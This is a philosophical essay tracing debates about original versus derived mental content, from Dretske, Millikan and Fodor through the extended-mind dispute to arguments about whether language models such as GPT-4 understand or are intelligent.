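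Grzankowski uses a creature that learns to reach for fruit hanging overhead. Some invented numbers will illustrate how reward could do the work. Suppose that fruit is present half the time. An inner state S is active on 90 of every 100 occasions with fruit, and on 10 of every 100 without. Reaching costs the creature 1 unit of energy, and a fruit is worth 3. Over 200 occasions, this gives:

| | Fruit present | No fruit | Average result of reaching |
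|---|---|---|---|
| S active | 90 | 10 | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 |
| S not active | 10 | 90 | 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 |

A creature that reached every time would get 100 fruits, worth 300, and use up 200 by reaching, for a net gain of 100. If it reached only when S was active, it would get 90 fruits, worth 270, and use up 100, for a net gain of 170.

The creature doesn't have to do these sums. Suppose it begins by reaching at random. Each reach made while S is active moves the strength of the link between S and reaching a tenth of the way towards the result, which is 3 − 1 = 2 if the creature gets fruit and −1 if it gets nothing. If the link starts at 0, one success raises it to 0.2, a second raises it to 0.38, and a failure then lowers it to about 0.24. In the long run it hovers around 1.7. The corresponding link for when S is *not* active drifts towards −0.7. If the creature mostly reaches when the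 relevant link is above zero, with an occasional random try, it ends up reaching when S is active and otherwise keeping still.

S gains this control because it correlates with fruit. If S had been active on half the occasions with fruit and half of those without, the average reward for reaching would have been 0.5 whether S was active or not. Reward would then have produced a creature that reached all the time, and S would have had no special influence on its arm.

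Suppose red leaves cause the false alarms. By the strict definition, S indicated fruit-or-red-leaf and never fruit, because P(fruit | S) is only 0.9. But reaching for fruit strengthened the link, while reaching for leaves weakened it. As Rupert explains, this is how Dretske narrows the many things a state indicates to its content. S has the function of indicating fruit, so the creature makes a mistake when a leaf activates it. In Rupert's example, the "cow" state comes to control fetching a milking stool, which is useful with cows but not with horses.

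Reward can't distinguish between all possible meanings, though. If every fruit the creature ever ate contained sugar, its history fits "sugar overhead" as well as "fruit overhead". This is the same problem as Dennett's "glug", and he would say that no fact settles which one S means. But even if he is right, S plainly doesn't mean *leaf*, and no interpreter had to rule that out.

### Millikan on the users of a signal

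Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) gives more weight to what happens after a representation occurs. Millikan distinguishes the mechanisms that produce a representation from its *consumers*, the mechanisms that use it to guide what they do. A representation's content is the condition that must hold for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains why they exist.

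One of her examples is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers dive. Diving at the slap has helped beavers survive because danger was sometimes nearby, so the slap means danger. If a beaver slaps its tail at a floating log, the slap is a false alarm.

A signal of this kind can be wrong most of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a beaver loses 1 unit of feeding time when it dives, that getting caught is equivalent to losing 100 units, and that only one slap in twenty coincides with real danger. Diving at every slap then prevents an average loss of 5 units and uses up 1. Beavers that dive will do better than those that don't, and on Millikan's theory the slap means danger even though there is probably no danger on any given occasion. Such cases are more difficult to explain with a theory that begins with reliable indication.

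Philosophers call both theories *teleosemantic* because both make content depend on what a state was selected or recruited to do. The theories also give the same answer to the puzzle that Dennett's survival machines raised. Even without an interpreter, there is a fact about which effects of a state kept it in use, and a standard of correctness can be based on that fact.

Millikan and Dretske differ about whose history can give a state content. For Millikan, natural selection can do so, which means an animal could inherit a state that has content the first time it is used. Dretske came to insist that thought requires learning by the individual, and his argument against artificial intelligence relies on this.

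### Fodor's attempt to do without history

Jerry Fodor wanted to explain error without appealing to functions or the past. He began with what he called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol in the mind stands for whatever reliably causes it. This theory faces the disjunction problem: if shrews sometimes cause my "mouse" symbol, then it seems to mean mouse-or-shrew. Fodor's solution, published in 1987, was *asymmetric dependence*. Shrews cause the symbol only because they look like mice and mice cause it, but mice don't depend on shrews in this way. If I learned to tell the two apart, mice would still cause the symbol and shrews would stop. So the symbol means *mouse*, and I make a mistake when a shrew causes it.

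In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, Robert Cummins doubts that the asymmetry is real. Fodor needs it to be true that shrews wouldn't cause the symbol if mice didn't, and false that mice wouldn't cause it if shrews didn't. Both animals cause the symbol by looking mousey. If that look stopped causing the symbol, neither animal would cause it, so both statements would be true. If a disease changed how mice look, shrews would still cause the symbol, so the first statement would be false. Fodor gets the pattern he needs only by imagining one kind of break for mice and another for shrews. Cummins admits that he has no decisive reply to someone who accepts this, but he thinks that such a theory no longer explains why the symbol means *mouse*. He suspects that Fodor has the explanation backwards, and that shrews cause the symbol by mistake because it already means *mouse*.

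He also imagines a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her inner symbol means *mouse*, because only a mouse will do for the potion. But the symbol would have no link to mice if it had no link to shrews, so each link depends on the other. Fodor answers that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this ad hoc. Still, this answer shows the main difference between Fodor and the other two, because a theory based on present dispositions allows a system to have original content from the moment it exists.

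### The soprano and the thermostat

A state can have content that makes no difference to what happens. Dretske's example was a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings may mean *love*, but the glass would still have broken if the same sound had meant something else or nothing. Grzankowski adds that the glass would not have broken if she had sung about love an octave lower. The creature's reaching seems similar at first, because electrical signals move its arm, and signals with the same voltages would move it whatever they meant.

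Dretske replied that there are two different questions about why something happened. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he explains the difference with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the *structuring causes*, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect.

A thermostat also has both kinds of cause. When the room cools, a strip made of two metals bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. That sequence is the triggering cause, and no amount of physical detail about it would explain why the bending strip turns on the boiler rather than, say, the washing machine. An engineer used the strip as the boiler's switch because its shape indicates the temperature. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door when the day gets warm. Guests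 who knew how the strip and the motor worked would still wonder why the thermostat was there. It might be there to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

The strip's relation to temperature matters in the thermostat only because an engineer knew about it. In the fruit creature, reward connected S to the arm because S correlated with fruit, and no one had to know about the correlation. The broken glass has no such history of learning. Dretske thought that when learning connects an inner state to behaviour in this way, the state's meaning explains why it has the effects it has, without itself producing the movement.

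Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out a problem with this account. S represents fruit only after recruitment, so S's earlier correlation with fruit, rather than its content, explains the connection. For this and other reasons, some philosophers doubt that content explains anything.

### Why Dretske thought intelligence couldn't be artificial

Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, applied these ideas to machines. According to one reader's notes on the paper, *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, he said that computer scientists think of intelligence as like wealth, which only people with more than the average amount of money have, while philosophers think of it as like money, which everyone has some of. Dretske was asking the philosophers' question of what it takes to have any intelligence at all, so how high a machine scored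 was irrelevant.

Having thoughts and doing things is not enough, on his view. "The thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing," as Grzankowski quotes him. Together with the theory in *Explaining Behavior*, this gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A system behaves intelligently only if it does what it does because of what it thinks.
2. That requires the content of an inner state to help explain why the state causes the action.
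3. Content can explain this only if the system itself came to connect the state with the action because of what the state indicated.
4. If designers make the connection, it is their knowledge that explains it, as with the thermostat.
5. So intelligence has to come from a system's own learning, and nobody can build it in.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports that Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because what is artificial can't be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in artificial neural networks in his own book five years earlier. The conclusion depends on what "artificial" means. If an artificial system is one whose *abilities* people installed, the argument applies to a program like SHRDLU. If it is just a system that people made, nothing in the argument stops them from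 making one that then learns for itself. (Whether training a neural network is learning of the right kind is a further question.)

Block considered his lookup machine unintelligent because its processing was too simple. On Dretske's view, it would be unintelligent because nothing it has learned explains why an entry in its table controls a reply. The programmers' knowledge explains the replies, and if the machine had come about by accident, nothing would explain them. The rat with the lever meets Dretske's condition but might fail Block's, because the process that links its light-detecting state to its paw may be very simple.

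Step 3 is the one that critics have attacked most directly. Butlin describes an objection by Dennett, who asked in 1991 why *learning* has to make the connection, rather than evolution or design. One reply is that plants would then qualify as thinkers. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, changes colour at the height of summer, so it must have some inner state that tracks the season and causes the change, but nobody thinks it changes colour because of what it believes about the date. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. It shows that an inherited connection isn't enough for thought, but not that learning is the missing requirement, because a gilia lacks almost everything else that thinkers have. Butlin suggests one might add that agents need some independence from the information that went into their initial forms, and then grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument.

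Ludwig's objection from the *plasticity* of behaviour matters more for general intelligence. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might return the insult, hit you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want at the time. Dretske's recipe explains why one inner state causes one kind of movement, but it does little to explain how a state can contribute to indefinitely many actions, including ones the system has never tried. Dretske could say that a system recruits a belief to play a flexible role rather than to cause a particular movement, but Ludwig doubts that reward could shape such a role. Each reward strengthens whatever happened just before it, while the role would have to depend on the contents of many other states at once.

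Lockery and Stich reach a similar conclusion from biology. They find the recipe a quite realistic sketch of simple learning. Physiologists had long known of nerve cells whose activity varies with touch or with what an animal sees, and of places in the brain and spinal cord where stimulation produces a twitch or a blink, though in 1989 they still knew little about how reward connects the two. But Lockery and Stich think the kind of representation Dretske described is useful in animal psychology and a poor model of human thought. If they are right, his argument may show where the simplest original content comes from, but the flexible use of content that makes an intelligence *general* still needs an explanation.

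### States that acquire their content later

*Philosophical Studies* printed a reply directly after Dretske's paper. In *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, McNamara (1993) distinguishes two processes that are easily confused. A system can acquire a new inner state that represents something, or a state it already has can come to represent something. Dretske's theory requires a history before there is any content, but this doesn't mean that the history must produce the state itself. McNamara suggests that engineers could "pre-load" a machine with states destined to acquire particular contents once it starts interacting with the world. He thinks this preserves Dretske's general approach while making it compatible with a modest version of the old hopes for AI.

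A fruit-picking robot might leave the factory with a detector already connected to its arm and a mechanism that weakens any connection that wastes energy. On its first morning, the connection between detector and arm exists because an engineer put it there, as in the thermostat. A month later, it still exists partly because the detector's state has coincided with the presence of fruit. If the detector had responded to red leaves all month, the mechanism would have weakened the connection and the robot would have stopped reaching. So the robot's own history with fruit helps explain why the state still moves the arm, even though no part has been added and the robot may behave exactly as it did at the start.

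Dretske himself seems to have left room for this. On Rupert's account of his theory, a state can become a representation when reward gives it control of a movement, or when reward maintains control that was innate. If reward can do this for an inborn connection, it is hard to see why it couldn't do the same for one installed in a factory. The engineer's ability to predict the outcome doesn't change this, just as a pupil's thoughts are still the pupil's own when a teacher foresees them.

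However, pre-loading works only for machines whose successes and failures can change them. A robot that couldn't lose the connection would keep reaching for whatever its detector responded to, so the month of fruit-picking would explain nothing. Like Harnad's appeal to feedback, pre-loading also leaves open whether the standard of failure belongs to the machine or to a trainer.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, then two systems can be physically identical even though only one of them has thoughts. Donald Davidson imagined such a pair in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on philosophy. Davidson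 held that the two differ, even though nobody can tell them apart. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he never learned the word.

Teleosemantics has the same consequence. No ancestors passed Swampman's brain states on to him, and no rewards shaped them, so they have no functions and can't be about anything. Fodor's theory can allow them to have content, since Swampman's present dispositions match Davidson's. Searle could also accept that Swampman has thoughts, because his brain has all the usual causal powers.

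Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. Ludwig makes the same point with a simpler case. If you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what he did by his reasons, and Ludwig thinks this is especially clear if the person is you. Dretske's theory has an even stranger result, because it allows Swampman to gain thoughts by learning. The first time he picks an apple he has no thought of an apple, but after enough successful picking he does, even if the process that guides his hand hasn't changed.

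One defence is that whether some things are genuine depends on their origins. Dretske wrote that a $100 bill or a Rembrandt from someone's basement may pass as genuine without being so. However, nobody thinks that a banknote's authenticity explains how it folds or burns. Intelligence is supposed to have something to do with how well a system performs, and Swampman performs as well as Davidson did. Dretske could answer that history does explain something here. There is a reason why the fruit creature's brain connects being under a fruit with raising its arm, whereas in Swampman the same connection is a gigantic coincidence. This is a real difference, but critics deny that it is a difference in intelligence.

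Millikan accepts the consequence. She regards her theory as an account of what content is in actual animals, like the chemical account of what water is, and she doesn't think that intuitions about impossible coincidences can refute it. This is a reasonable way to defend a theory of content, but it limits what anyone who accepts it can mean by saying that intelligence requires original content. Swampman would be as flexible as any human being and have no original content, so the requirement couldn't mean that flexible behaviour is impossible without it. It could still be true that flexible behaviour never in fact occurs without it, since the only known ways of producing a brain involve a long history of selection and learning.

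Copying is a more realistic case for machines. Suppose that engineers copy everything stored in an experienced fruit-picking robot into a new one of the same design. Unlike Swampman, who arises by coincidence, the new robot has its states because of the old robot's successes. On Millikan's approach, those states could inherit their functions, as an animal's states do, but on the view Dretske took in 1993, they would have no content until the new robot had a history of its own.

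## 2001 to 2023: original content as a test for cognition

Dretske, Millikan and Fodor wanted to explain how a state could have content of its own. From 2001, other philosophers used the same idea to decide which processes count as cognitive. The dispute that prompted this was about a notebook, and computers were only a side issue.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that the mind doesn't always stop at the skull. They compared two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes anything useful in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed this before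 he opened the notebook, because the written address does for him what a stored memory does for her.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. He says that one could just as well claim Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and nobody describes her that way. Clark counts an object as part of someone's mind only if the person has it reliably available and typically uses it, trusts what it provides more or less automatically, and can easily get at the information. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book in a home library doesn't. Clark thinks that Google on a phone also fails, because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

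### Adams and Aizawa's two conditions

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, replied that Inga's memory and Otto's notebook differ in more than whether they are inside the skull. They allowed that cognition could extend beyond the body, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey, but thought that in fact it hardly ever does. To show this, they needed a "mark of the cognitive", something that separates cognitive processes from all others. They had no complete mark, but they proposed two necessary conditions.

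The content condition is that "cognitive states must involve intrinsic, non-derived content". Printed words mean what they do by convention, but no convention makes a brain state part of your thought that the cat is on the mat. So Inga's memory meets the condition, but the address in Otto's notebook doesn't.

A system can meet the condition without separate inner symbols, because the content *roses are red* might be spread over its whole state, with no part that means *roses*. A process can also include elements that lack original content. Adams and Aizawa admitted that they didn't know how far "each cognitive state of each cognitive process" must have original content. The brain's code might include something like brackets or punctuation marks, which have a function but aren't about anything.

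Adams and Aizawa base part of their case for the condition on how people understand speech. Someone who hears "The horse raced past the barn" usually takes it for a complete sentence. If the next word is "fell", the listener has to start again and work out that the horse that fell was one somebody had raced past the barn. Adams and Aizawa infer that the listener's language system formed a hypothesis about the sentence and then had to revise it, and a hypothesis must have content. This is a decent reason to think that understanding speech involves content, but it doesn't show that the content is original. To argue that it is, they rely on the absence of any convention about brain states and on the regress of interpreters.

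The mechanism condition is that a cognitive process must be of the right causal kind. Francis Bacon's list of hot things included sunlight, damp hay and horse dung, but no single theory turned out to explain the heat in all of them. Adams and Aizawa think that processes with the same outward results can differ just as much in how they work. In their view, a look-up program like Block's would not be cognitive. They said the same of the chess computers of 2001, which considered millions or billions of moves, while grandmasters' eye movements suggested that they considered very few.

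Otto fails this condition too, since he has to turn pages and read, and Inga doesn't. Human memory also follows regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Adams and Aizawa don't expect to find these regularities in notebooks, card indexes or strings tied round fingers. However, they concede that cognitive science knows rather little about cognitive mechanisms, so they can't specify the right kind. Clark suspects that the brain's own mechanisms are varied, and notes that some visual processes use a form of table look-up. If he is right, a process can't be ruled out as cognitive just because it involves looking things up.

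### Diagrams in the head

One of Clark's counterexamples to the content condition uses an imagined diagram. Suppose you solve a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, one for doctors and one for musicians. The overlap stands for people who are both, but only by convention, and picturing the circles is part of a cognitive process. So some cognitive states seem to have derived content.

Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that although convention explains what circles on paper mean, it doesn't follow that it explains what a mental image means. The image could get its content naturally, as an image of a tree does. Perhaps nobody would picture circles for this purpose if such diagrams hadn't been invented, but nobody would picture cars without the invention of cars either, and that doesn't make the content of our thoughts about cars conventional.

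They also point out that people can't give something a meaning by agreement unless they can identify it. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but not that a certain pattern of firing nerve cells does, because nobody can yet identify the pattern without first working out what the person is thinking. This explains why brain states don't get their meaning by agreement, as flags do, but it doesn't apply to all machines, since the engineers of a computer register can identify its patterns.

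Their reply is more convincing about the circles than about the sets. You could decide that the overlap stands for people who are neither doctors nor musicians, and you would then reason differently with the same picture. That part of the meaning seems to depend on your decision, though still not on anyone else's interpretation. The image also already represents circles, and Adams and Aizawa require only that a cognitive process involve some original content. Clark's example would refute the stronger claim, which they never made, that all of its content must be original.

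### How much is "some"?

Clark thought the concession about brackets left no objection for him to answer, because if some parts of a cognitive process can lack original content, the notebook could be one of them. Adams and Aizawa replied that he had misread them. They had meant that a cognitive process could include an occasional item with no content, but that a process with no original content anywhere is not cognitive.

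Whether the notebook passes now depends on what counts as the process. The address in the shut notebook is only ink, but when Otto reads it, the process includes his thoughts, which have original content. In a reply that follows Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark argues that this larger process passes, and that they have given no reason why each part should pass by itself. Even if consciousness were essential to having a mind, nobody would demand that every part of a mind be conscious. He also describes a case he considers stronger than the diagrams, in which Martians are born able to store images of printed pages and read them later in their heads. The images are only copies of conventional writing, but he thinks we would readily count them as part of the Martians' memory.

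Adams and Aizawa answer that being connected to a cognitive process doesn't make a thing part of it. When the metal strip in a thermostat expands, it controls the heating of a whole room, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. That is true, but it concerns where processes begin and end, which the content condition doesn't determine. Requiring "at least some original content" is precise enough to exclude a process that has none, but it can't exclude Otto's reading of his notebook without a separate rule about boundaries.

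The vagueness matters for machines too. Suppose engineers assigned meanings to 999 of a robot's 1,000 kinds of inner state, and the robot's own learning gave original content to the remaining kind. If states of that kind take part in everything the robot does, each of the robot's processes involves some original content. But the argument about general intelligence has a stronger premise, that the representations that produce flexible behaviour have original content. Adams and Aizawa don't defend that premise, and anyone who does will have to explain how much original content is enough and where it has to occur.

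O'Regan, in a doctoral thesis on the extended mind, thinks the debate stalled because both sides accepted that mental states need non-derived content. Clark accepted this requirement largely for the sake of argument, since he doubts that brain states have contents of some special kind. The notebook debate provides little independent support for the requirement because it mostly took it for granted.

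### Ramsey's case against defining cognition by representation

In 2017 the philosopher William Ramsey argued that even people who are convinced that brains use representations shouldn't define cognition by them. He counted Adams and Aizawa's content condition as a version of this mistake. Ramsey has doubts about many supposed representations, but his argument didn't rely on those doubts.

One of his complaints is that such a definition excludes theories before anyone has tested them. For instance, Esther Thelen and Linda Smith explained, without appealing to representations, how children learn to walk. If cognition requires representations by definition, their account can't be a theory of cognition, however well it works.

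The definition also harms the representational theory of mind, the view it is meant to protect. That theory is interesting because it might have been false. If nothing counts as cognition unless it involves representations, "cognition involves representations" is trivially true and explains nothing. Researchers who count as cognitive scientists only if they study representations will also be tempted to find them everywhere. Ramsey thinks this has happened with many neural network models, whose units people call representations although, as far as he can see, they only pass activity along.

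Ramsey compares the case to consciousness. People once assumed that everything mental was conscious, and psychologists learned a great deal after they dropped that assumption. He would rather identify cognitive science by what it tries to explain, such as perception, memory, learning and language. This makes B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who wanted no inner representations in psychology, a student of cognition, and Ramsey accepts that result.

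Adams and Aizawa have a possible answer. They say that their claim is about which processes will turn out to form a natural kind, and that they don't care who gets to use the word "cognitive". This makes the content condition an empirical hypothesis, so a successful theory of memory or reasoning that did without original content would count against it.

Much the same applies to general intelligence. Ramsey's argument doesn't affect the prediction that flexible behaviour won't occur without original content. But the view that a machine could behave perfectly and still lack intelligence looks very much like the kind of definition he rejects. Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, is more dismissive. He thinks the question of whether cognition requires representations is probably spurious, and that trying to answer it has no practical or theoretical use.

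### Doubts that anyone can define cognition

*On (not) defining cognition* (Allen 2017) argues that "cognition" is too general a term to be worth defining. Biologists get by without an exact definition of life, and people who study fish don't worry that some fish are warm-blooded or a few have placentas. Likewise, cognitive scientists study particular capacities, such as memory and decision making, without defining cognition.

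Allen discusses a 1972 experiment on *Salmonella* bacteria, which tumble at random until they meet a rising concentration of a chemical that attracts them, and then swim towards it. When Macnab and Koshland suddenly raised the concentration everywhere at once, the bacteria stopped tumbling and swam off in various directions, although no direction was better than any other. They had apparently compared the present concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in quotation marks, which biologists have increasingly dropped. Allen thinks that asking whether the bacteria have genuine intentionality will not teach anyone more about such mechanisms. The distinction between derived and non-derived content, he writes, "has no status within the science". He adds that researchers who build general architectures for AI also work without first defining cognition. They combine models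 of abilities such as problem solving and learning into systems that can handle harder tasks.

In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin makes the more limited claim that nobody can currently define cognition. People don't seem to share an everyday notion that a definition could capture. In a Swiss survey that Facchin cites, 44% of people thought that robots are genuinely intelligent and 56% thought that they aren't. A scientific definition should come from cognitive science, but the field has split into rival traditions that imply incompatible definitions. People who study plants and microbes tend to favour undemanding definitions, while those who work in robotics and AI favour stricter ones because they know that very simple devices can move around skilfully. Experiments can't easily settle the disagreement, since the traditions also disagree about which findings are relevant.

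Because there is no agreed definition of cognition, nobody can use one to establish that cognition requires original content. This doesn't show that cognition can occur without original content, and Facchin allows that "cognition" may refer to something real that nobody can yet define. Some philosophers define cognition by a cluster of typical features, none of them necessary. On such a definition, a lack of original content might count against calling a machine cognitive without ruling it out, although Facchin objects that clusters always leave borderline cases.

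### Applying the test to computers

Adams and Aizawa imagined a golden age in which scientists have discovered the mind's own program and run it on a machine. The machine multiplies 347 by 957 in exactly the steps that some person uses. They maintained that it still lacks cognition unless its states meet the conditions for original content. They didn't claim that no computer could meet those conditions. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, quotes their 2008 book as explicitly not presupposing that machines can't have non-derived content. He thinks that even a notebook could have it in principle, though he would be very suspicious of a theory on which ordinary notebooks do.

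Adams and Aizawa designed their test to keep notebooks out of the mind, and it excludes a computer only if all of the computer's states are like notebook entries. The marks in Otto's notebook have their meaning by convention and do nothing until he reads them. An entry in a computer's register acts without a reader, but engineers chose what it was for. A state that a machine's own learning has shaped and connected to action may differ from a notebook entry in both respects.

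To classify such a state, one needs a theory of what gives a state its content, and Adams and Aizawa don't commit to one. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010), a response to their work, calls this "a glaring hole" in their position. In his reply to another critic, Justin Fisher, Aizawa says that he and Adams only wanted to draw attention to an existing research project. Notebooks can be classified without choosing a theory, since almost everyone agrees that written words have borrowed content, but machines that learn can't, because the theories disagree about them.

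The meaning of "derived" is also somewhat unclear. According to Aizawa, the 2008 book requires representations that mean what they do independently of other representational capacities. Fisher objected that many human states would fail this requirement, because memories, for example, seem to get their content from perception. Aizawa replied that "derived" here means *conventional*, and that one part of the brain doesn't set up conventions for another. He gives the example of a simple computer that adds one to a number. People decide that a row of four 1s stands for four. The machine adds another 1 and so, in a sense, derives a representation of five. But the content came from the people's decision, and the calculation was a derivation in a different sense.

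The two wordings can give different results for a machine. Suppose it learned to recognise tumours from scans that doctors had labelled. Its inner states depend on the doctors' ability to represent tumours, so they might fail the independence requirement. But nobody agreed that any particular state would stand for a tumour, so the states' content, if they have any, may not be conventional.

### Not cognitive and not intelligent

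Otto's notebook fails the test, but the dispute is about whether it is part of his mind, not whether it is intelligent, and he finds the museum either way. For a computer, the question is whether the whole system is intelligent, and Adams and Aizawa's conditions don't address that. They judged chess programs not to be cognitive in the way human players are, but this had no bearing on who would win. Aizawa (2017), in *Cognition and behavior*, argues that cognition is not a type of behaviour, and that we shouldn't try to understand cognitive processes by starting from behaviours we already regard as cognitive. If he is right, we can't tell what a machine can do just from the fact that its processes aren't cognitive.

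To conclude that the machine isn't intelligent, one has to add the premise that intelligence requires cognition. This sounds safe if "cognition" means whatever processes produce intelligent behaviour, but then a machine that behaves intelligently already has cognition, whether or not its content is original. If "cognition" instead means a natural kind that includes human memory and perception and always involves original content, the premise is the bold claim that only processes of this kind can produce intelligence. An argument that uses the first meaning to make the premise sound safe and the second to exclude the machine is invalid.

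Adams and Aizawa's own approach allows for intelligence without cognition in the strict sense. Fisher had suggested that cognition might be a broad category like flight. Aizawa replied that the category "locomotion through the atmosphere" doesn't help someone who designs helicopters or studies birds, because the two fly by such different mechanisms. He meant this as a reason for science to prefer narrower categories. But helicopters do fly, and general intelligence may be a similarly broad category if it is judged by what a system can do.

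## 2020 to 2026: the argument applied to language models

Language models are hard to classify using the distinction between original and derived content. Nobody assigns meanings to their inner states, but everything they learn in the first stage of training comes from human writing. By 2019, models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 were fluent enough that some researchers described them as understanding language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means.

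### The octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. For example, one pair joins "Open the window!" with the intent of getting a particular window open. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

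They illustrate this with a story in which two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A itself.

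Small talk goes well, because a chatty reply only has to fit with what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may well accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus can't help, and A would have noticed the deception if the bear hadn't eaten A first.

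Searle's man in the room answers perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their argument therefore supports the riskier reading of the originality requirement, on which flexible behaviour can't occur without the right kind of meaning. When they typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2 in December 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chatbots respond to the plea with sensible advice.

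That doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller, because their claim was only about systems trained on nothing but predicting text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, or from exercises in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. Most current chatbots have had training of this broader kind. Bender and Koller also discuss a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program, which they think it couldn't do. They concede that this code includes unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input, but reply that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them. Ordinary writing also contains many reports of what somebody said and what happened next, and it is an empirical question whether a model needs special equipment to learn from them.

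*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objected that "understanding" refers to more than one thing. Obviously, text is enough to learn from if the word means knowledge of how a language is structured, but a learner also needs motor skills if it means being able to act in the world. The paper also questioned the octopus story, since an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

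In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions. Asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, it should fail, because nothing in its training connects the words to the pictures. A more recent reply, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), reports that the vectors of a text-only model and those of a vision model are arranged so similarly that a simple linear transformation maps one set onto the other. If "dog" and "wolf" are close together in the text model, pictures of dogs and wolves will tend to be close together in the vision model. The paper infers that text alone can carry "implicit grounding". Form may therefore contain more information than Bender and Koller allowed. However, researchers usually find such a transformation by starting from words and pictures that they have already matched, and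 a text-only model is not given these matches.

### Sparks of general intelligence

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a study in which they tested GPT-4 on new problems in mathematics, programming, vision, medicine, law and psychology. They concluded that one could reasonably see it as an "early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". They treated the ability to combine information from different fields and apply skills in new contexts as an important measure of intelligence. This measure is close to the definition of general intelligence as flexibility across many tasks, and it includes no requirement about representation or content.

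In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 for unusual combinations because it might have seen the answers to standard questions during training. They judged that one conversation about university mathematics showed "profound understanding", even though GPT-4 made a mistake in a formula. They admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

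Grzankowski replied that this was the wrong kind of evidence, because the team had borrowed tests from psychology that rely on background knowledge. When a child points to where somebody will wrongly look for cookies, psychologists infer that the child is thinking about what that person believes. They can infer this because evolutionary biology and studies of the brain give them good reason to expect that much the same goes on in a child's head as in an adult's. When a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, similar evidence makes it less likely that the crow is just running through a fixed routine. There is no such evidence for GPT-4, which runs on silicon and was trained on a large part of the internet. Grzankowski allows that it might have an alien sort of intelligence, but thinks that we would need a test for that sort of intelligence.

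Grzankowski also worries that GPT-4 could be a mimic. His first example is Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse who seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for 7 × 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators varied who was present and whether the questioner knew the answer, and discovered that Hans was responding to people's unintentional cues. They discovered this without examining the horse's insides, so the example shows only that tests of behaviour need to be well designed. Block's lookup machine suits Grzankowski's purpose better, because it would pass every behavioural test its programmers had provided for.

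According to Grzankowski, these mimics can lack two things. Block's machine lacks flexibility, since it can only follow its table. The octopus is flexible and learns as it goes, but it lacks sensitivity to meaning. Bender and Koller say that the octopus probably doesn't comprehend that the signals have a meaning, and Grzankowski thinks this asks too much. One can't explain what it takes to understand language by requiring that a system already understand it. His own requirement, in step 2 below, is weaker. The argument runs roughly as follows:

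1. The kind of intelligence used in language and problem-solving requires cognition.
2. Cognition requires a system to process symbols at least partly because of what they mean.
3. A system could produce the same behaviour without doing this.
4. So behaviour alone can't establish that a language model is intelligent, and researchers have to examine how it produces its answers.
5. Learning can give an inner state a meaning that no engineer assigned, and can make the state guide behaviour because of that meaning.
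6. So a machine that learns could meet the requirement, and an examination of its inner workings could provide evidence that it does.

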